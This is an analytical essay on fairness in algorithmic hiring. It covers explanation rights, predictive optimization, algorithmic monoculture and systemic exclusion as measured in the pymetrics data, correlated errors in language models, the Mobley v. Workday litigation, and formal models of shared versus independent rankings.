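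Vredenburgh wants institutions to give two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can contest it. The other describes what generally leads to the result people want, so that they can plan. Neither has to describe every step of the computation. An Australian program for detecting welfare fraud, for example, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. A one-sentence description of this method is enough for people with seasonal work to see the mistake.

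This right would do more against arbitrary rules than Creel and Hellman's account of explanations suggests, because an institution that has to state the reasons for its rule can't do so honestly if it has none. But Vredenburgh takes no position on how many labour-market decisions require an explanation, so her argument is strongest for courts, schools and welfare offices and may not help the programmer.

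Disclosure also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that people can use what they learn about a rule to correct a false rejection or to gain an approval they shouldn't have. Publishing the Australian formula mainly helps people correct errors, while telling applicants that the video tool scores people higher when a bookshelf is visible would mainly help those who own one. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what really produces good results, so that they improve themselves rather than how they appear, but that works only if the institution's rule rewards real improvement.

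In *No right to an explanation*, the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue more broadly that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. According to the summary in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

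Explanations are often a step towards an appeal, but Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* cites evidence that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. A right to appeal might therefore make decisions less accurate overall, although a person with a false bankruptcy on her record could reasonably say she is still owed a correction.

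### Is a good prediction a good enough reason?

An institution may justify its criteria by saying that they predict the outcome it cares about. Barocas and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for making decisions by a rule learned from outcomes in this way. The reasons for such a rule are only as good as the target the institution chose to predict, even though the rule seems hard to call arbitrary.

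They give the example of an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers chose healthcare costs as the target. Because Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. If the health system wanted to help the sickest people, costs were a poor measure of need, and the algorithm was arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. If the system only wanted to save money, the algorithm may have served that aim well. It would then not be arbitrary in their sense, but patients should object to the aim.

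Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan criticize the whole approach in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Narayanan draws on the paper to argue that an algorithm needs its goals stated in advance, and that officials have no principled way to do this. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that administrators discover how they weigh, say, speed against accuracy only by choosing between actual policies. If a computer needs the weights first, they may be set by whoever argues most persistently, or by programmers who pick whatever is easiest to measure.

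Deliberation can also go wrong. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and seldom explained why. Having to name a target would at least have forced the authorities to say what they wanted. The criticism is also much weaker for a lender who cares only about repayment than for a public body with several duties.

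The allocation of Covid vaccines is an example of the public case. One study calculated that when doses were scarce, giving them to the most socially active people instead of the oldest could save vastly more lives. Wang and her co-authors thought that the policy the United States adopted did notably well at balancing several values. A government that followed the calculation could have given every citizen a clear and accurate reason for their place in the queue, but frail older people could still have objected that it owed them protection.

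## Do shared algorithms reject the same people everywhere?

Creel and Hellman object to arbitrary decisions only when they are made on a large scale. Suppose the rule against applicants without Docker spreads from one firm to most firms that hire programmers, because they all rent the same program. The rule is no more arbitrary than before, but the programmer can no longer avoid it by applying elsewhere. Creel and Hellman think that excluding her from most of these firms requires a justification, although her rejection by a single firm did not.

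They argue first that losing access to most jobs or most loans harms people in ways that many moral theories object to, though for different reasons. It can stop people from developing their abilities, leave them too few options to direct their own lives, or put them at the bottom of a social hierarchy. An employer can at least defend a program that works by saying that it finds good workers, but even this defense is unavailable for an arbitrary program, which serves the employer badly.

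American discrimination law has a similar requirement. If a hiring rule excludes far more members of a protected group than other people, the employer may have to show that the business needs the rule, and a rule that doesn't help the business fails that test. Creel and Hellman in effect extend this requirement to people who have no race, sex or age in common but happen to fit a pattern that many employers' programs reject.

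A rejected applicant's complaint is stronger when more of the sector is closed to her and when what she loses is more important. If only two firms use the same bad program, her complaint is weak. But even an accurate program might not justify shutting her out of a profession, since it only helps companies reach their own goals. Creel and Hellman therefore want remedies that make decisions less uniform across firms, whether or not the shared rule is arbitrary.

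One difficulty is that no single employer excludes her from the sector. Each rejects her once, perhaps without knowing which program the others use, and if one rejection needs no justification it is unclear who owes her one for the total. The company that sells the program is a natural candidate because it knows how many employers use it, but it can reply that employers make the decisions. (Critics also ask whether anything is unfair if the number of jobs stays the same and someone else gets hired.)

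Creel and Hellman would let the state stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but they doubt this would be enough. Rival companies often train on the same data, especially where good data is expensive. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that American medical algorithms are trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. Programs from different companies could then make the same errors.

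### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

A monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, worked out how to measure whether a monoculture excludes the same people everywhere. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker to whom a person applies rejects them, and the systemic exclusion rate is the share of people to whom this happens. (The paper's own term is systemic failure, which also covers people whom every program misclassifies.)

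Some people would be unlucky everywhere even if employers had nothing in common. The researchers therefore compare the rate with a baseline of independent decisions. If k employers reject shares r₁ to rₖ of their applicants, then:

baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

homogenization = systemic exclusion rate / baseline

Independent decisions give a homogenization of about 1. Anything higher means that rejections cluster on the same people.

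Suppose ten employers screen the same applicants and each rejects half of them. If they decide independently, all ten reject about 1 in 1,024 applicants. If they all run the same fixed program on the same files, all ten reject the same 50%, which is 512 times as many, so homogenization is 512. In both cases, the average applicant passes five screenings and each employer rejects half its applicants, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

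A high figure does not prove unfairness. If the ten employers were hiring lawyers and half of the applicants had never passed the bar exam, all ten would be right to reject that half. Human employers also agree with each other, sometimes because they need the same skills and sometimes because they share prejudices. But some firms are more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could avoid much of it by applying to other firms.

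They also tested whether programs built from shared parts fail the same people. On three datasets common in fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased this homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Homogenization was greater when developers trained only a simple final layer than when they adjusted the whole model.

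These were laboratory tests. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial AI systems for text, images and speech, and found some cases that every available system got wrong. But they had no data on job applicants.

### Three million applicants and one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), again including Creel, published the first large measurement from real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Pymetrics could not veto the findings.

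Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

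The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most people applied only once, but over 500,000 applied to several positions. Among those who applied to four, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%.

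Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) got no recommendation. The same rough calculation predicts 0.02%, or nobody. The researchers calculated their baseline more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. The share who got no recommendation was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

Identical models explain little of this. Pymetrics used 42 models at more than one employer, but very few people were assessed by the same model at two employers, and most of the people rejected by every model had been assessed by different ones. The models still had a lot in common, because 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application within 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, those results would have counted in all their applications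 for almost eleven months. Kahneman's occasion noise, which normally affects one decision, could therefore affect every decision made about that person during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked for a comparison in which the companies did not all use the same vendor. They used data from Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which applications led to a call or message from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues grouped the applications that shared a name and other personal details, as if one person had sent them.

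| Applications per invented person | No reply from any employer, if decisions were independent | No reply from any employer, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and the 3.2% represents only four fictitious applicants out of 124. In both datasets, roughly the same share of people who applied to ten jobs were rejected every time, but for different reasons. The 108 companies turned down about three-quarters of applications, so some people would be rejected ten times by luck. Pymetrics recommended more than half, so luck alone should have left almost no one with ten rejections.

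Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, which left employers little to agree about. The pymetrics applicants were real people, and some may have been less suited than others to most of the jobs, so different vendors might also have rejected many of the same people. Separating the two explanations would require several vendors' decisions on the same real applicants, which nobody has published.

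### Could they have applied somewhere else?

Algorithms allow an experiment that would be impossible with recruiters. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics assess them with hundreds of models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. They got complete results for 939 people and 495 models. No one failed every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11%.

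Everyone in the sample was recommended by at least one model, but few people could apply for 495 jobs, many of them in other countries or professions. In a more realistic version, the researchers limited each person to models that shared some applicants with those the person had actually faced, which left about 145 models per person. They then drew some of these models at random and counted how many people got no recommendation.

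With the real models, people needed 25 applications each to bring the share without a recommendation below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Only 19 of the 3.4 million people in the records had applied to 20 or more positions through pymetrics. A recommendation only sends an applicant on to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

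The simulation weakens the claim that shared algorithms blacklist a person everywhere, because at least one model recommended each applicant. But an applicant can't know which models would recommend her. Because the models use the same stored results, she also learns less from each rejection than she might think about whether she is bad at the work or only bad at the games.

The study's main limit is that it observes recommendations, not hires. Bommasani and colleagues think an employer was very likely to reject anyone pymetrics did not recommend, because there were about 2,400 applications per position, but they could not check this. Some clients divided applicants into five tiers instead of two. In earlier research on smaller pools, people an algorithm ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. The 4% could therefore include people who got a job.

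The researchers also had no data on how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted job performance. The study shows that rejections clustered on the same people, but without this data it can't show whether those rejections were arbitrary. This matters for the argument from scale because employers could offer at least Creel and Hellman's weak justification for the exclusions if the models were accurate, but not if the games measured nothing useful. The results may also not carry over to vendors that read résumés.

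### Disparities that disappear in the average

A shared algorithm can exclude groups as well as individuals, and American regulators have a standard test for this called the four-fifths rule. It compares how often an employer selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the practice has an adverse impact on the group, which can lead to an investigation. Adverse impact alone doesn't make a practice illegal, since the employer may be able to show that the practice serves a business need.

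The answer depends on which decisions one counts together. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two positions:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Position B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.83 |

Position A fails the test, but the vendor passes if it reports the combined figures. The equal treatment at position B makes the combined disparity smaller without helping anyone who applied for position A.

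Something like this happened at pymetrics. Across all applications, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at the company had earlier published a similar analysis and found no cause for concern. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. The first set of positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the second received about 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended each group as often as the most recommended group for the same position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

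Hundreds of tests will produce some disparities by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and without the correction the share for Black applicants would be 17.6%. They also left out the roughly 60% of applicants who did not state their race, which probably hid further cases. The disparities appeared even though the games contain no names or addresses and pymetrics says it adjusts every model to reduce such disparities, which suggests that neutral-looking inputs are not enough to solve the problem.

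Testing by position seems right, because an applicant wants a particular job and American guidelines already apply the rule job by job. Guidance on New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms, seems to conflict with this approach. It describes an audit of data a vendor collected from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of the employers' data.

The rule rests on a disputed legal theory, disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In 2025 President Trump challenged the theory in Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". Bommasani and colleagues write that the order's effect on future policy is unclear. An executive order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In a note to employers, *Discrimination Lawsuit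 Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips forecast few or no new federal cases under the theory, but more claims from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

A stronger four-fifths rule also wouldn't do much about systemic exclusion. The people every employer rejects may have no protected characteristic in common, and the data the federal government collects from employers can't be used to follow one applicant from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to them.

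### Different language models, similar mistakes

Choosing different language models helps employers avoid this problem less than one would expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that pick among the three wrong ones at random would match only a third of the time.

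Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore produce fewer false rejections in total, but those that remain may fall more often on the same people. Some of the agreement could arise because the questions that good models still get wrong include the hardest and most misleading ones, and because the answer key is sometimes wrong.

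The résumé experiments of 2026 also found weaknesses that models share. All four of Roy and colleagues' models tended to favour the second résumé, but this need not disadvantage the same applicant everywhere, because a résumé that comes first at one firm may come second at another. Castleman and colleagues found preferences by race and sex in several models, which are more worrying because an applicant's race and sex are the same at every firm.

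Counting vendors is therefore a poor way to measure a monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same people, and that how much one company's models differ from each other depends on how the company builds them.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit about a shared screening product is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some of the plaintiffs' rejections came within hours of the application, and that the plaintiffs question whether a person had looked at their files. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases. Workday denies this and says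 its tools consider only qualifications.

The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application had an independent 1 in 13 chance of success, fewer than 1 in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But applicants and jobs differ far too much for this calculation to show what caused Mobley's rejections.

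Much of the case has been about who is responsible for decisions that employers make with a vendor's program, the question that Creel and Hellman's argument left open. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

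In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday objected that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. Applicants' differing qualifications also did not matter at this stage. Their common injury was losing the right "to compete on equal footing with other candidates", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

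Workday lost further rulings in 2026. In June, Judge Lin held that people outside California could sue under California law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

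The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Workday's filings, the company says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the vast majority of those people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

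Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on a disputed Workday feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If so, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that an algorithm caused them. But the comparison is crude, because most applications fail with or without the feature, and it could raise an applicant's rejection rate from 90% to 95% without changing what she reports.

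The plaintiffs' claims all concern discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. They don't allege that the software is arbitrary, and American discrimination law would offer little support for that claim. Even if Mobley wins, the programmer whom every firm rejects for inexperience with Docker will have no case unless that inexperience is much more common among a protected group, such as people over 40.

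## Is a shared algorithm unfair if the number of jobs stays the same?

When every firm with the same screening program rejects the programmer, other people get the jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan use this fact to defend monoculture, arguing that a shared algorithm may change who goes without a job but has little effect on how many people do. Raghavan's position is unexpected because he and Jon Kleinberg published an influential mathematical argument against monoculture in 2021.

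### Three candidates and two jobs

Hedden and Raghavan examine an extreme case in which algorithms do all the hiring. The firms take turns, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. They reason that if monoculture is fairly harmless here, milder forms probably are too. Even when all the firms share one ranking, a candidate the first firm rejects may get a job at the second, because the person the first firm hired is no longer available. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Peng and Garg made the same point about jobs and college places earlier, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023).

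Using several algorithms instead of one does not give each candidate a better chance of getting a job, even though the algorithms are unlikely to all rank her low. Suppose candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C misses out only when she comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings.

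If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings:

| Firm 1's first choice | Firm 1 rankings with this first choice | Firm 2 rankings that then leave C out | Pairs in which C has no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (those with B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (those with A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 (C already has a job) | 0 |

C gets no job in 12 of the 36 pairs of rankings, which is again one in three. Both algorithms rank her last in only 4 of those 12. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, she is second on both lists but gets no job.

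The argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. If each firm instead hired everyone who scored above, say, 70, then using different algorithms would get more people into work, but only because the firms would be offering more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect much lower unemployment under polyculture, though they acknowledge that firms with the same ranking may all pursue the same few people and leave some jobs unfilled.

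### Which people lose out?

The example also assumes that every ranking is equally likely, whereas real algorithms may be biased against particular groups. Hedden and Raghavan ask whether monoculture makes it more likely that a whole group, such as ten people of the same ethnicity among the 100 candidates, gets no jobs. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can, just as C can miss out after coming second twice. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

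Even if not every member is excluded, a group also suffers when many firms are each a little less likely to choose its members. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for this in ten open language models from ten developers. They asked each model to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, sexes and ages. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

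The base models, which had learned only to continue text, excluded 5.6% of applicants in this way. After developers trained them to be useful assistants, the same models excluded 17.3%. The trained models' decisions were more alike, probably mainly because the models gave more weight to qualifications. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants who seemed to be 45 or older and 14.5% of those who seemed 35 or younger.

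The overall rise doesn't contradict the defence, because the experiment had no fixed number of jobs. The age gap is harder to dismiss, because if most models favour younger people, they will get more of the jobs however many there are. Using different models wouldn't solve this, since these ten came from different developers and most still favoured younger people. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct under monoculture, because the results depend on one ranking rather than on many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

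A related worry is that a shared algorithm will leave the same people jobless year after year. This would happen if its rankings never changed, whereas under polyculture the results could still vary with the order in which firms hire. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a decent algorithm updates its rankings to reflect new credentials and recent performance, and that polyculture can leave the same person jobless even when rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If both algorithms reverse their rankings the next year, Firm 1 hires C and Firm 2 hires A, so B is jobless again.

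This reply is weaker for people who have never had a job in the field. Recent performance can raise the ranking of someone who is working, but a person without a job has none. An algorithm that rewards recent performance could widen the gap that the first year's ranking created. The same could happen under polyculture, so the outcome depends on what the algorithms reward as well as how many there are.

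### Effort and gaming

An applicant who fails one interview can practise for the next, but practice seems pointless if a central platform has already scored her for every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is true only of a crude monoculture whose algorithm ignores anything people can change. They also doubt that every opportunity to try harder is fair, because wealthier people can often afford to apply more widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from an American college application system showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

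Extra applications help much less under monoculture, because the same algorithm judges each one. Kim and colleagues, who found that different language models make similar mistakes, also simulated a market in which people applied to between 1 and 30 firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when the firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same language model. A shared algorithm therefore reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many firms, but it also weakens the usual remedy for someone it has misjudged, which is to apply elsewhere.

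The opposite worry is that monoculture encourages gaming, meaning attempts to raise a score without getting better at the work. If all firms use one test, a trick that beats it works at every firm. If they use different tests, a trick may help on only one, while getting better at the work helps a little on each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant might still do best by gaming one firm's test and ignoring the rest. They suggest that an ensemble of many algorithms would make a trick against any one of them less useful.

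### Is being considered worth something?

Creel has developed her objection further in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan summarize and criticize. She starts from the premise that mistakes are inevitable but human mistakes usually vary from person to person, according to the announcement of a talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025). She asks whether it is unfair for a shared model to keep making the same mistake about a few people, and whether the answer depends on bias against a group.

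Creel bases her argument on contractualism, a moral theory from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that a system is acceptable only if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject it. She thinks people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap, practical alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. She is discussing programs that decide which applications a recruiter reads. In her view, an applicant has a chance at a job only if the program's score guarantees that a human will consider the applicant.

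Hedden and Raghavan compare this with a sports league. A team that fails to reach the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it would be absurd to say it had no chance when the season began. Likewise, applicants have a chance while they are preparing their applications. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an interview can bring confidence and practice, and that human attention might be valuable in itself. But they think it is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never learns that a person read her file.

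The sports analogy is apt when the screening tests something relevant that applicants can influence, since a team misses the playoffs because it lost matches. If a program applies the baseless rule about Docker, the programmer had a chance beforehand mostly in the sense that nobody yet knew what the program would do with her file. But this is an objection to the rule, and it would apply even if only one firm used it.

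Another advantage of Creel's argument is that the number of people considered can vary even when the number of jobs is fixed. Two firms can interview the same person, although they can't both fill their only job with her. Suppose ten people apply to two firms, and each firm interviews five people and hires one. If the firms share a program, it selects the same five people for both, and the other five get no interview. If the firms choose independently, each person has a one in four chance of getting no interview.

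| | One shared program | Two independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| People with no interview | 5 | 2.5 on average |
| People with no job | 8 | 8 |

The pymetrics study measured something like the first row, because Bommasani and colleagues knew which applicants the models recommended but not who got a job. Hedden and Raghavan's defence is about the second row. Rejections can cluster on the same people even when the number of jobs is fixed, so the clustering doesn't show that monoculture left more people unemployed.

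Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of outcome with real résumés. In their first test, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, the same three-quarters of applicants would be rejected by every firm.

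In a second test, each firm had one job and each applicant could accept only one offer. With a shared model, the people who got jobs now ended up, on average, at firms they liked better, because firms usually wanted the same applicants, who could then choose among them. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between exclusion and applicants' welfare. But the average covers only people with jobs, so we can't use it to judge whether the trade-off was fair to rejected applicants.

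Whether the first row matters therefore depends on how much an interview is worth. It may be worth more than Hedden and Raghavan allow if repeated rejection makes people stop looking for work, a danger Bommasani and colleagues mention. Each round of hiring could leave the same number of people jobless while more of them give up looking.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Monoculture could lead firms to hire less suitable people even if the number of jobs stays the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or the algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

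Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to an employer. The chance of a particular ranking falls with every pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order. One more wrong pair makes a ranking half as likely if it comes from recruiters, but only 0.46 times as likely if it comes from the algorithm. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average gain depends on what both firms use:

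| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 it got with recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

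The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm must take the algorithm's next choice. If the second firm has its own ranking, it can often hire that ranking's first choice. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one is, on average, better than its second choice. The benefit of having a second ranking can outweigh a small gain in accuracy from sharing the algorithm.

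Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur if two conditions hold: first choices are better than second choices in the way just described, and a firm does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then less likely to take the best person. Both conditions always hold when errors follow the pattern in the example, but not for every kind of error. In one common model, independence has no value. With 15 candidates and a certain distribution of errors, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

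The calculated losses are also modest. In one example with three candidates, monoculture reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm eliminates the loss. The model shows that better individual decisions don't always add up to better hiring, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster.

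### When many judgments find the best people

The effect can be much larger with many firms. In Peng and Garg's model, every candidate has a true value, and a firm sees that value plus a random error. Because the firms are alike, they all set the same minimum score for an offer. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for a candidate, so she gets a job only if that score meets the minimum. Under polyculture, each firm has its own score for her, and she gets a job if the highest one meets the minimum.

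Relying on each candidate's highest score rewards luck less than it may seem to. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single error often moves a candidate up or down by 10 points, but the largest upward error out of 1,000 is usually about 32 points, give or take 4. Since this is true for every candidate, the highest scores are close to the true values plus the same 32 points or so. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the firms together hire almost exactly the best people, even though each firm's own ranking may be poor.

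Under monoculture, the same number of people miss out, but more of them are people the firms would have hired if they had known everyone's true value. The shared algorithm gives their places to weaker candidates who got lucky scores. These false rejections give the people left out a better complaint than the number of jobs does, and could be unfair even if total unemployment doesn't rise.

The proof assumes that very large errors are rare enough (technically, that the tail of the error distribution is lighter than exponential). Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, found that the benefit can reverse under other assumptions. If a few recruiters wildly overrate people, a candidate's highest score depends mostly on whether she met one of them. With errors of this kind, good and bad candidates' chances of getting a job approach equality as the number of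 firms grows.

Hedden and Raghavan raise the more practical objection that errors in real hiring are not independent. Employers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. When many firms share a prejudice, applying to more of them doesn't give a candidate independent assessments.

They also expect competition to limit the damage. If the shared algorithm overlooks good people, a firm can profit by looking for them another way. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied firms that freely choose between shared and independent rankings. They proved that such firms together achieve at least half the best possible total value, and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in markets of this kind. This guarantee is not very reassuring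 by itself, although the loss will often be much smaller than half. It also can't cover every case. If some workers cost more than they produce, the total value in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can be negative even when a positive total was possible.

### Combining the algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan's strongest reply to the informational objection is that monoculture can use the same information as polyculture. Instead of relying on 50 separate algorithms, 50 firms could all use the average of those algorithms' scores. This ensemble would still be a monoculture, because every firm would use the same score.

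They tested the idea in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve. The errors in the firms' estimates were half as spread out as the true values. In one version, the firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, firms with ten jobs each made offers at the same time, and candidates chose among them. Over 1,000 runs, firms using the ensemble hired the best people on average, followed closely by firms in the polyculture, with firms using an ordinary shared algorithm further back.

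The ensemble performed best because it used every estimate in every decision. In a polyculture, each firm uses only its own estimate. The market combines these estimates indirectly, but it relies on each candidate's highest score, which is a cruder method than averaging. The ordinary shared algorithm did worst because it had only one estimate per candidate. The simulations therefore suggest that the amount of independent information used in the decisions matters more than whether firms share an algorithm.

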